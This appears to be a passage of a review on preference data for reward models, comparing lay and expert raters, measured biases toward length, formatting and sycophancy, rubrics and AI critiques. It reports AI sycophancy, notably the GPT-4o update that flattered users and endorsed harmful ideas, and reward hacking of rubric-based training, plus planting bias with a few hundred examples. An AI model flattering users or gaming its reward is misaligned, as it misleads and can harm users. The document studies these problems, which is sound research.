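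The human majority is a weak standard for length and sycophancy. On average, 71.9% of the raters of a length pair and 74.1% of the raters of a sycophancy pair voted with the majority. If three people voted by tossing coins, an average of 75% would vote with the majority, though the comparison is only approximate because the raters could also call a tie. Some of the models' apparent mistakes on these features may therefore be noise in the human votes.

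Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, on which all four reward models had trained. When only one of two answers was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to rewards of about 0.64 for structure and 0.18 for jargon, if the answers don't differ systematically in other ways.

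The researchers conclude that reward models can turn small imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences. But this happens to some extent even when a reward model fits the data perfectly. Suppose a model adds 0.64 to the score of every structured answer. If two answers differ only in their structure, it will score the structured one higher every time, even though raters chose such answers only about two thirds of the time. The percentage of pairs in which a model favours a feature therefore doesn't show how large the reward for that feature is.

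Most people preferred the shorter version, so the disagreement about length needs another explanation. The reward model may have learned to favor length from answers whose extra words were informative, then kept favoring it when the extra words added nothing. Raters can therefore teach a model a bias that they would reject in a direct test.

The Skywork data also can't show how much of this comes from lay raters, because, as Wang and colleagues note, Skywork combines labels from people and AI models. Some AI judges seem to have stronger biases than people do. The three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

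### Repairing a reward model with counterfactual examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with further training. They looked for pairs in the Skywork data where neither answer had a particular feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer while keeping the same answer as the preferred one. A reward model that had learned to favour jargon, for example, was then trained on pairs in which the answer with jargon lost. The researchers made between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs for each feature.

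This reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the results varied a good deal between features:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. The models' average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

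The method assumes that the feature is undesirable, which wasn't true of structure. People preferred the structured answers about as often as the original reward models scored them higher, so training the models against structure moved them away from human judgement. A developer who uses this method should first check whether raters like the feature when nothing else changes.

### Planting a bias with a few hundred examples

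Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed all examples with bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, and the formatted answer was always the winner.

The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs, counting a tie as half a win. The researchers planted the two biases separately.

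| Share of planted examples | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before Zhang and colleagues removed the formatted examples, so 0.70% of it was at most about 500 pairs. The planted pairs were probably so effective because the two answers in each pair differed only in formatting and no other examples contradicted them. In ordinary data, a formatted answer sometimes loses to a plain one with better content, so a few biased raters would have less influence. They could still matter for a feature that is rare in the data.

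Ordinary users' choices also contain formatting biases that nobody added deliberately. In about 50,000 votes from Arena, 38.8% of the chosen answers had a list, compared with 31.7% of the rejected ones. For bold text, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. Chosen answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160. These are only correlations, and better models may use more formatting.

The researchers then used their reward models to train assistant models based on Llama 3 8B. One of these already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used even more after training, even with the reward model whose data had contained neither. That reward model still had a slight preference for bold text, which may explain the increase. In a second experiment, formatting increased more when the assistant kept writing new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed batch. Repeated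 feedback gives an assistant more chances to learn what the reward model overvalues.

Deleting every formatted answer is not very practical, because in this dataset it removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model worse at judging other things. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, one for formatting and one for everything else, and uses only the second after training. With a small technical adjustment for rare features, this reduced the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 54.5% without lowering the model's accuracy on RewardBench.

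### Citations, confident wording and formatting

Reward models can also respond to the cues that make an answer seem wise. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers from Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3-Preference dataset and had a language model remove a cue from the better answer and add it to the worse one. They then counted how many of a reward model's correct judgements became incorrect.

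| Cue added to the worse answer | Correct judgements reversed, across seven reward models |
|---|---|
| Attractive formatting | 20% to 50% |
| Greater length | 13% to 38% |
| Confident wording | 6% to 28% |
| Citations or appeals to authority | 4% to 12% |

Appeals to authority misled the reward models much less than formatting did. Human raters didn't judge the edited answers, so the result doesn't show that people respond to the cues in the same way. Zhou and colleagues used another AI model to check that the better answer was still better after the edits.

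Some of the reversals would probably have happened with any rewriting. Across all the cues tested, one of the most robust reward models changed 288 judgements from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the models changed far more judgements from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

A reward model's accuracy on unedited answers is a poor guide to its biases. Two reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B chose the better unedited answer 83.1% and 83.0% of the time, but editing the answers reversed 23.3% of the first model's correct judgements and 11.4% of the second's. Zhou and colleagues attribute the second model's lower reversal rate to its larger and more carefully selected training data. They did not test whether using expert raters would have had the same effect.

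### Does data from specialists help?

HelpSteer3-Preference allows a rough comparison of lay and expert ratings, because Wang and colleagues recruited different raters for different subjects. Raters needed a relevant degree to rate answers about science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and work experience in software engineering to rate programming answers. Raters of answers to general questions needed neither.

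The researchers trained a separate reward model on each subset, starting from the same Llama 3.3 70B model, and tested them on two benchmarks. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with one that contains a deliberate error, sometimes a single wrong word. In its hard pairs, the wrong answer is also longer or has more formatting. JudgeBench pairs correct and wrong answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

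| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
| STEM | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% | 54.8% |

Neither group of specialists produced a model that was better on both benchmarks. The differences on JudgeBench are also small. If the test had 350 pairs, which would fit its percentages, the best and worst of these models differed by 11 answers. The STEM model did about as well as the general one after training on roughly a quarter as much data. This could mean that each specialist rating was more useful, or that the extra general ratings added little.

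The results for code are more surprising. The model trained on software engineers' choices had the lowest score for judging code on JudgeBench. On RM-Bench, it chose the correct answer in 94.0% of the easy pairs, where the correct answer had the more impressive style, but in only 52.2% of the hard ones. Wang and colleagues had asked these raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks counted only correctness. The engineers may have recognised the errors and still followed their instructions, in which case the reward model learned the developer's priorities along with the engineers' knowledge.

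A reward model trained on all three subsets together was also very sensitive to length. It scored the correct answer higher 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer, and 54.9% when the wrong answer also had headings, lists or bold text. The accuracy of a model trained on the dataset's multilingual subset fell only from 84.7% to 78.3% when the wrong answer was longer. That subset's raters had qualified through their fluency in a language, so subject knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference.

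Wang and colleagues then trained an assistant with each reward model. The assistant trained with the more length-sensitive model did better on three benchmarks, scoring 87.0 against 69.8 on Arena Hard. But AI judges scored the answers on these benchmarks, and they may share that model's bias toward long, formatted answers, in which case the bias would raise the assistant's scores.

### Why the subsets can't settle the question

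The subsets differ in too many ways for us to tell what expertise contributed. The general and STEM prompts came from one collection of conversations, and the code and multilingual prompts from an older one. Scale AI managed the raters for the general, STEM and code subsets, and another company, Translated, managed the multilingual raters. The multilingual raters expressed fewer strong preferences, perhaps because of how Translated had trained them or because their prompts were easier. The code raters had extra instructions about style, and the multilingual raters had to penalise answers in the wrong language.

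The general raters also weren't necessarily lay raters. The project didn't require them to have a degree or professional experience, but some probably had one or both. They never rated the same answers as the STEM and code specialists, so the groups' judgements can't be compared directly.

The dataset's high agreement figure is also of little help, because the researchers calculated it after removing many disagreements. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.89 overall and almost the same for the general, STEM and code subsets. Three to five people rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart.

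Suppose five people rate a pair of answers −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The method keeps 1, 2 and 2, which look like close agreement that the second answer is better, even though two raters preferred the first. If the −2 came from the only rater who noticed a serious error, the method has removed the most useful judgement.

An earlier dataset from the same project gives some idea of the effect. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference after similar filtering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated 0.389 for the related HelpSteer2 ratings with the disagreements included. Some of this gap may arise because HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately instead of comparing the two.

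### Experts and crowdworkers rating the same answers

MultiPref would allow a much fairer comparison. For each of its 10,461 pairs of answers, two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers chose the better answer, so both groups saw the same prompts and answers. Raters counted as experts if they had a graduate degree, which doesn't in itself make someone an expert on the question. Raters also recorded whether their preference was clear or slight, and which answer was more helpful, which was more truthful and which was more harmless.

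*Diverging Preferences* reports low agreement across all raters, with a weighted kappa of 0.268. In about 39% of pairs, the raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In a sample of these pairs, the researchers attributed the disagreement to length in 38%, formatting in 20%, and errors in only 14%. Some pairs had more than one cause.

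The sample includes only pairs that raters disagreed about, so it leaves out those where all four missed an error. The results also don't show how often the experts disagreed with the crowdworkers rather than with each other. For both reasons, they are at most tentative evidence that expert knowledge would settle few disagreements.

When raters disagree in this way, reward models tend to score the answers almost as if the raters had agreed. A model the researchers trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two answers when the raters had agreed and 1.22 when they had not. Training an assistant with this model would push it strongly towards one group's preferences even where raters were divided. The researchers' alternative reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, was better at identifying which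 pairs would divide raters.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used MultiPref's four ratings per pair to rank pairs by how many raters had agreed. They then trained a reward model to predict a larger gap between the two responses' scores for pairs with more agreement. A single rater's choice can't provide this information because it doesn't show whether the other three would have agreed.

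The method scored 3.0 percentage points higher than a standard reward model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark unrelated to MultiPref. It matched the standard model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the raters' own reports of a clear or slight preference raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance, and using the time they took to decide did not help. However, if all four raters choose a wrong answer because it is longer, the method treats this as a strong preference and trains for a larger gap.

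Neither paper trained separate reward models on the experts' and the crowdworkers' labels. Kaufmann and colleagues used one randomly selected label for each pair, and RE-PO, which also used MultiPref, estimated the reliability of individual raters instead of comparing the two groups. A researcher could make the comparison fairly simply by training one reward model on the experts' choices and another on the crowdworkers', then testing both on RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer is longer. If the expert-trained model chose the correct answer more often, the likely reason would be a difference between the raters, though that difference could be in care as much as in knowledge.

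### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had a public problem with feedback from ordinary users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, began to endorse harmful ideas after an update on 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites Bloomberg's reporting that a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations received several that celebrated hunger.

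OpenAI soon withdrew the GPT-4o update and restored an earlier version. Its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". According to a fuller copy on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to help shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI said that for this update it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

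A simple example shows why the weight of such feedback matters. Suppose one reward model scores a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while another, trained on users' thumbs-up ratings, scores the flattering answer 1.0 higher. If the users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer leads by

0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.12

If they count for 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.16, even though no user has changed their mind and neither reward model has become less accurate at predicting the ratings it learned from. These figures are only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published the weights it used. In its response, OpenAI said that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

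In a longer account in early May, OpenAI acknowledged that before the release, some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because its other evaluations looked good and users who tried the update seemed to like it. The testers, who were experts in how a model should behave rather than in the subjects people ask about, had noticed a problem that the users' ratings did not reveal. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI now thinks developers should test for personality problems as they would for any other safety risk.

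## Can lay raters be helped to judge more like experts?

Lay raters can probably be helped to judge more like experts, at least on mistakes that they can look up or that an expert has described in advance. This gives developers a third choice besides relying on lay raters' unaided judgement and paying experts for every comparison. But much of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have often tried these methods with experts or AI models, or have measured the resulting reward model instead of the raters' accuracy.

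### Clearer instructions

Raters who decide for themselves what makes an answer better may choose by length or tone. Instructions can direct their attention to errors instead, and they cost very little. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) revised their instructions over several pilot rounds while building *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for models that judge answers about images. Three raters decided whether each answer was correct. Some raters in the pilots objected to ambiguous details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told raters to concentrate on major errors, including major omissions.

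Unanimous judgements of correctness rose from 61% to 75%. If every answer is clearly right or wrong, and each rater independently has the same accuracy a, three raters agree with probability

a³ + (1 − a)³

The two agreement rates then correspond to accuracies of about 85% and 91%.

But agreement can also rise while accuracy falls. Suppose an answer contains a small error that matters, and each rater notices it half the time. Three raters will all agree only 25% of the time. If new instructions tell them to ignore small errors, they will always agree, wrongly, that the answer is correct.

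These raters were also experts. Yasunaga and colleagues recruited them in mathematics and 30 other subjects, and offered $250 an hour. A lay rater with the same instructions may not know that changing a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams is a major error. In Wu and Aji's study, telling crowdworkers to judge accuracy separately from other qualities did little to help them.

### Time and search tools

Lay raters can gain some of the knowledge they lack by looking things up. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of collecting judgements, using the same raters but a different set of answer pairs for each. The researchers used the judgements to improve a reward model's training data, then measured the model's average benchmark score.

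| What raters had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new judgements (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| A full protocol with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Under the full protocol, raters had to use a search engine for tasks that involved checking facts, and had an AI model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

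Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 is much harder to explain by chance. The protocol combined several kinds of help, so the result doesn't show how much search contributed. It also doesn't show how close the raters came to expert judgement.

Letting lay raters search the web is probably not enough. Hosking and colleagues told their error checkers to use Wikipedia or Google, but the checkers still missed most factual errors. A lay rater may not recognize which claims are doubtful, or may stop at the first page that seems to support a claim.

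Experts would still have some work to do even if lay raters had an answer key. Yasunaga and colleagues took AI answers to exam questions, selected those with the right final choice, and asked experts to check the reasoning. They discarded about 40% of these answers because the reasoning was flawed. A lay rater with the key would have seen that the final choices were right but might well have missed the flaws.

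### Written reasons

A developer can also ask raters to explain each choice. This should make it harder to choose on a first impression, because the rater has to find something specific to say. Szymanski and colleagues' study can't show whether this works, because only the experts had to give reasons.

A fairer test would randomly assign half of a group of lay raters to explain their ratings, then compare both halves' ratings with checked facts. The explanations can't be used to check the ratings, because Wu's participants wrote plausible reasons for choices they hadn't made.

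Written reasons have another use, which is to give the reward model information that a bare choice leaves out. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), an AI model writes a critique of two answers, and the researchers score how well its points match a person's. Suppose the person makes four points and the model makes five, three of which match. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and the combined score is

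2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The model therefore gets less credit when it picks the right answer for reasons the person didn't give. This helps when the person has found a real error. But if a lay rater wrote "detailed and accurate" about a long wrong answer, the same method would teach the model to repeat the mistake.

### Hiding the source and evening out the style

Hiding an answer's source stops raters from judging it by its author. This matters most when some answers come from people and others from AI models, as in Meincke and colleagues' experiment, where labelling the source made people less likely to choose the AI's advice. Raters who produce preference data usually compare anonymous answers already, so the cues that could still bias them are mostly in the text.

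Developers can reduce differences in style by taking both answers from one model. Yasunaga and colleagues used one model to generate ten answers to each exam or mathematics question, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The two answers could still differ in length or confidence, but not because they came from different companies' models.

Alternatively, an AI model could rewrite both answers in the same plain format before raters see them. Someone would have to check that the model hadn't changed any claims. Rewriting could also remove qualities that users value, such as a helpful layout, so raters would have to judge those separately.

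A reward model trained only on the plain versions would learn little about style and could keep any preference it already had. Zhang and colleagues' reward model still slightly favoured bold text after they had removed every formatted example. The developer could instead collect judgements on the plain versions and use them to label the original answers. The reward model would then train on comparisons in which polished but wrong answers lose, much as it does with counterfactual examples.

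None of this gives raters knowledge they lack. A rater who doesn't know the right dose still can't recognise a wrong one in plain text, and may have to guess.

### AI-written critiques

An AI model can read the answers first and list possible mistakes, so that the rater only has to check them. This should reduce the influence of fluency by directing the rater's attention to particular claims. But the model can miss errors and flag correct claims as mistakes.

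In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in an automatic fact-checker. They took AI answers to medical questions and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or an invented study. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged the error serious enough to change diagnosis or treatment.

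The fact-checker split each answer into claims, turned each claim into a search query and checked whether the results supported it. The researchers tested it on 380 pairs of answers, each an original and a version with an inserted error, that an earlier grading method had scored equally. It picked out the inserted error as a checkable claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged it in 87.5% of those, or about 78% overall. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of these claims may have been real mistakes.

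The false alarms make such flags much less useful to a lay rater. Suppose a rater compares one sound answer with one that contains an inserted error. If the checker flags the error 78% of the time and separately flags something else in 55% of all answers, it will flag about 90% of the bad answers and 55% of the good ones. A rater who picks the unflagged answer, and guesses when both or neither is flagged, will choose correctly about 67% of the time.

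People would do better than this if they could tell real errors from false alarms. Farrow and colleagues tested the checker without human raters, so they didn't measure how many false alarms people would accept. Sergeeva and colleagues' participants often followed an AI's bare verdicts, half of which were wrong, which suggests that lay raters would accept quite a few false alarms.

Lay raters can thus come to defer to the critique. A rater who can't check what an answer says about carbohydrates may not be able to check the critic's objection either, and the critic may seem wiser because it appears to have found a mistake. If all the raters see the same critique, its mistakes also bias them in the same direction. Five independent raters who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct majority decision about 84% of the time. If they all follow a critic that is right 80% of the time, each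 rater becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

Developers could make raters less likely to defer to a critique by recording their choice before showing it, and by linking each objection to the passage that supports it. Developers could also ask for arguments for and against each answer, since balanced explanations produced the least false trust in the experiment discussed earlier. To test whether these measures work, they would have to plant some false objections and count how many sound answers raters reject because of them.

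### HealthBench and expert-written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to a prompt. Experts can write it once, and other people or AI models can then apply it to any number of answers. They check specific points, such as whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance, rather than judge its overall quality.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the best-known example. It consists of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Most criteria apply to one conversation, while 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for content an answer should avoid. An answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum available. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 3,474 of the rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews. In those rubrics, the median number of criteria was 12,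 and about 30% of all criteria described something to avoid.

OpenAI had physicians grade AI answers against the consensus criteria, usually two per judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met in 77% of their grades, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Their actual agreement of 77.5% therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

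Differences in graders' strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in grades. Graders disagreed more often when a conversation lacked information or had unclear wording (28.0%) than when the medical question was uncertain (13.4%) or there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Adding the missing details might therefore help more than finding better graders, although these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

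GPT-4.1, the AI model that OpenAI used as a grader, matched physicians' grades about as well as physicians matched one another. It scored 0.709 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across topics. These comparisons don't include lay people applying the criteria, so they can't show whether lay raters would do equally well.

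An experiment with three AI graders suggests that criteria listing specific facts would help lay raters most. Farrow and colleagues found that the graders differed widely in how well they recognised false medical answers when they used a general rubric, but much less when the rubric listed specific facts. A lay rater could check whether an answer gives the dose in the rubric, but would need medical knowledge to judge whether a treatment is "appropriate".

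### What expert-written criteria miss

When Farrow and colleagues graded their altered medical answers with HealthBench's rubrics, the original and the altered version most often got the same score. Counting ties as half, the original scored higher 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the hardest errors to detect, although the clinical reviewers agreed these could change a patient's care.

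The physicians had to write their criteria without knowing which mistakes an answer would contain. If a rubric rewards an answer for recommending paracetamol, an answer that recommends a hundred times the safe dose may still get the points. In one test, the grader detected 90.6% of fabricated evidence when criteria for known types of error were added, but it also often labelled genuine evidence as fabricated, especially when the study was newer than the grader's training data.

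The wording of criteria causes problems too. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 conversations. Some of its criteria give full points for meeting "at least one of the following", so an answer that meets one of four requirements scores as well as one that meets all four. When the researchers split such criteria into separate items and regraded the same answers, scores in the affected conversations fell by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the answering model and grader.

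Splitting all the bundled criteria did not change the ranking of six models. But preference data consists of comparisons between individual answers, and splitting a criterion could turn a tie into a clear win. Splitting isn't always the right correction, since a physician may have meant that any one of the listed actions was enough.

Most of the criteria seem medically sound. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reports that guidelines supported 881 of 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional and contradicted 28. An AI model made these comparisons, and the researchers estimated its error rate at 3% or less. Missing criteria are therefore probably a bigger problem than wrong ones.

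### Rubric scores and overall preferences

A developer can turn a rubric into preference data by using it to score two answers and recording the higher-scoring one as chosen. The reverse is impossible, because a choice doesn't show which criteria an answer met (*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Developers can also skip the comparison and use the rubric score as the reward.

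Adding up points can hide a serious failure. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 3 points each for four pieces of background information. An answer with only the emergency advice gets 10 of 22 points (45%), while one with all the background but no emergency advice gets 12 (55%). *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a model in training can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones.

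Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small assistant model with rubric scores as the reward. When a weak AI grader applied the medical rubrics, three stronger models rejected a growing share of the criteria it newly marked as met, rising from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Training with the stronger grader did not solve the whole problem. AI judges using the rubrics preferred the trained assistant, but AI judges asked for an overall opinion preferred the original model. The trained assistant's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Human judges might have chosen differently. But AI judges often favour longer answers, so length bias is unlikely to explain the preference for the original model.

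By contrast, *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that, on standard benchmarks, its rubric-based judgements matched human preferences better than strong single-score reward models did. These findings are compatible because a benchmark tests judgements of existing answers, while training lets an assistant search for answers that satisfy the rubric without being good.

Combining the two kinds of judgement may work better than either alone. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, averaged a rubric score with an overall score and added automatic checks for requirements such as length limits. This raised one AI judge's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 85.1% to 87.1%. An AI model wrote the rubrics, so the result supports combining the scores but is little evidence about expert-written criteria. In the chest-pain example, overall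 scores of 80% for the emergency advice and 40% for the background information would bring the averages to about 63% and 47%, and the safer answer would win.

### How much expert time does each method need?

| Method | Work for experts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writing and revising one set for a project | Lay raters don't recognise a major error |
| Search tools | Checking a sample of judgements | Raters search for the wrong claim or trust a poor source |
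| Written reasons | Reading a sample | Raters give good reasons for bad choices |
| Matching styles | Checking that rewriting preserved the content | Raters still lack knowledge |
| AI critiques | Measuring missed errors and false alarms | Raters defer to the critic |
| Expert-written rubrics | Writing criteria for each prompt | The criteria omit an unexpected error |

Rubrics save expert time only if developers reuse them. Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to write a rubric for a prompt and five minutes to compare two answers directly. The rubric saves time only after six comparisons for that prompt. In a dataset with one comparison per prompt, writing rubrics would take six times as long as asking the expert to choose. Rubrics make more sense during reinforcement learning, when an assistant may write many answers to each prompt.

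Covering many prompts is still expensive. At 30 minutes each, writing rubrics for the 12,519 medical training prompts Mahmoud and colleagues used would take about 6,260 hours and cost almost $1.6 million at the $250 an hour Yasunaga and colleagues offered. Mahmoud and colleagues instead took their rubrics from RubricHub, an AI-generated collection.

Experts can also provide examples for AI raters to follow. When Liu and colleagues gave AI raters similar comparisons that people had already checked, a reward model trained on the resulting labels scored 0.9 points higher than one trained on ordinary AI labels. A developer could use a few hundred comparisons judged by pharmacists both as examples and to test whether lay raters had become more accurate with search tools or critiques, as long as it kept the test items separate from the examples.

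## Who should supply the preference signal?

Who should supply the preference signal depends on what the developer wants from raters. A pharmacist can judge a dose better than most people, but has no special claim to decide how a condolence note should sound or whether it is wrong to eat meat. Coyne distinguishes three roles raters can play (extension, evidence and authority) and argues that developers often mix them without saying so.

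### Extension, evidence and authority

When raters act as an extension of the developers, they apply the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They should choose as the developers would, and the developers can overrule them whenever they disagree. For InstructGPT, OpenAI chose contractors who agreed with its researchers, which fits this role.

When raters provide evidence, they tell the developers something the developers don't already know. It may be a fact about the world, such as whether a dose is safe, or about a community, such as whether its members find a word offensive. Disagreement from raters then gives the developers a reason to change their minds. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 project in this category because it mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

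When raters are treated as an authority, their choices count because of who they are, much as a legislature's vote counts even for people who think it is mistaken. A single rater doesn't have this authority, but Coyne argues that a group can have it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developers have agreed to accept its decisions.

Each role leads to different rules for running a project:

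| Role | Who should rate | Example of a question | What disagreement means | When to discard a rater's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Which answer fits company policy? | Mostly noise | When they often differ from the developers' choices |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Someone is mistaken | When checks show frequent errors |
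| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Views in the community differ | When the rater is careless, but not for unusual views |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the assistant be able to write this? | A conflict that needs a fair procedure | Not for disagreeing |

A developer who removes raters for disagreeing with its staff can't also claim that the public made the decision. Coyne warns that such a claim could make a company seem less responsible for harm, even though it kept control. Vague instructions can also lead raters to apply different standards. If a developer asks which answer is less harmful, one rater may apply company policy, another their community's standards and a third their own. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters often agree so little.

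### A dose, a condolence note and a moral question

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. The correct answer is a matter of fact, and the raters' role is to supply evidence about it. Developers without medical training have no judgement of their own for raters to apply, and a representative panel's vote doesn't determine which dose is safe. If one rater disagrees with the rest, the developer should look up the dose before discarding that label.

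A condolence note is a harder case. Coyne thinks a company may choose its assistant's general style, since the style affects its reputation and no style is objectively correct. The developers could use extension to make the assistant write plainly. But whether a religious phrase would comfort or offend a bereaved family is a fact about that family and its community, which the developers may not know. If 60% of raters like the phrase and 40% dislike it, a majority label hides the disagreement. It would be better to keep the percentages, or to train the assistant to ask who the note is for.

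Experts can give evidence about how farmers keep animals, but reasonable people who know the same facts still disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat. Coyne thinks raters should not serve as evidence on questions that no independent standard can settle, which leaves two other roles. The developers could decide for themselves that the assistant should explain the main positions (extension), or they could ask a representative panel whether it should take a side (authority). Coyne recommends the panel for political controversies.

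Neither disagreement on such a question nor a rater's change of mind is a reason to discard labels. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that people's moral preferences can change over time, and asks whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference or the later one. A filter that removes inconsistent labels would discard considered changes of mind along with careless errors.

### Can enough lay raters replace an expert?

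Domain experts notice errors that lay raters can't see, which is the best argument for using them. But lay raters are cheaper, and a majority of them can be right even when many individuals are wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem supports the point about majorities if each rater is right more than half the time and their errors are independent.

Take nine lay raters who are each right 60% of the time. Their majority is right if at least five of them are, and the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine correct votes add up to

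0.251 + 0.251 + 0.161 + 0.060 + 0.010 = 0.73

If one expert is right 80% of the time, it would take 17 lay raters to match that, but the lay raters can still cost less. At the $12 an hour that Szymanski and colleagues paid lay users, 17 five-minute judgements cost $17. One expert judgement of the same length costs about $21 at the $250 an hour that Yasunaga and colleagues offered.

Now suppose that a shared halo effect makes polished wrong answers look accurate, so that each lay rater chooses correctly only 45% of the time when the wrong answer is polished. Adding raters then makes the majority less reliable:

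| Number of lay raters | Majority correct on ordinary pairs | Majority correct when the wrong answer is polished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 9 | 73% | 38% |
| 17 | 80% | 34% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% |

Training on majority votes would also strengthen the error in the reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the polished wrong answer leads by about 0.20 in reward if the developer records individual choices, and by about 0.50 if the developer records only the majority choice of each group of nine.

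These percentages are illustrative, but 45% is plausible. In Wu and Aji's study, crowdworkers' ratings of short correct answers and long, badly wrong ones imply a similar figure, 42%.

This argument works even if polish sways experts too. If it lowers their accuracy from 80% to 60%, they are still right more often than not, and a majority vote of three experts reaches 65%. But an expert whose accuracy falls below 50%, perhaps on a claim outside their speciality, has the same problem as the lay raters.

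### Expert shortages and professional slant

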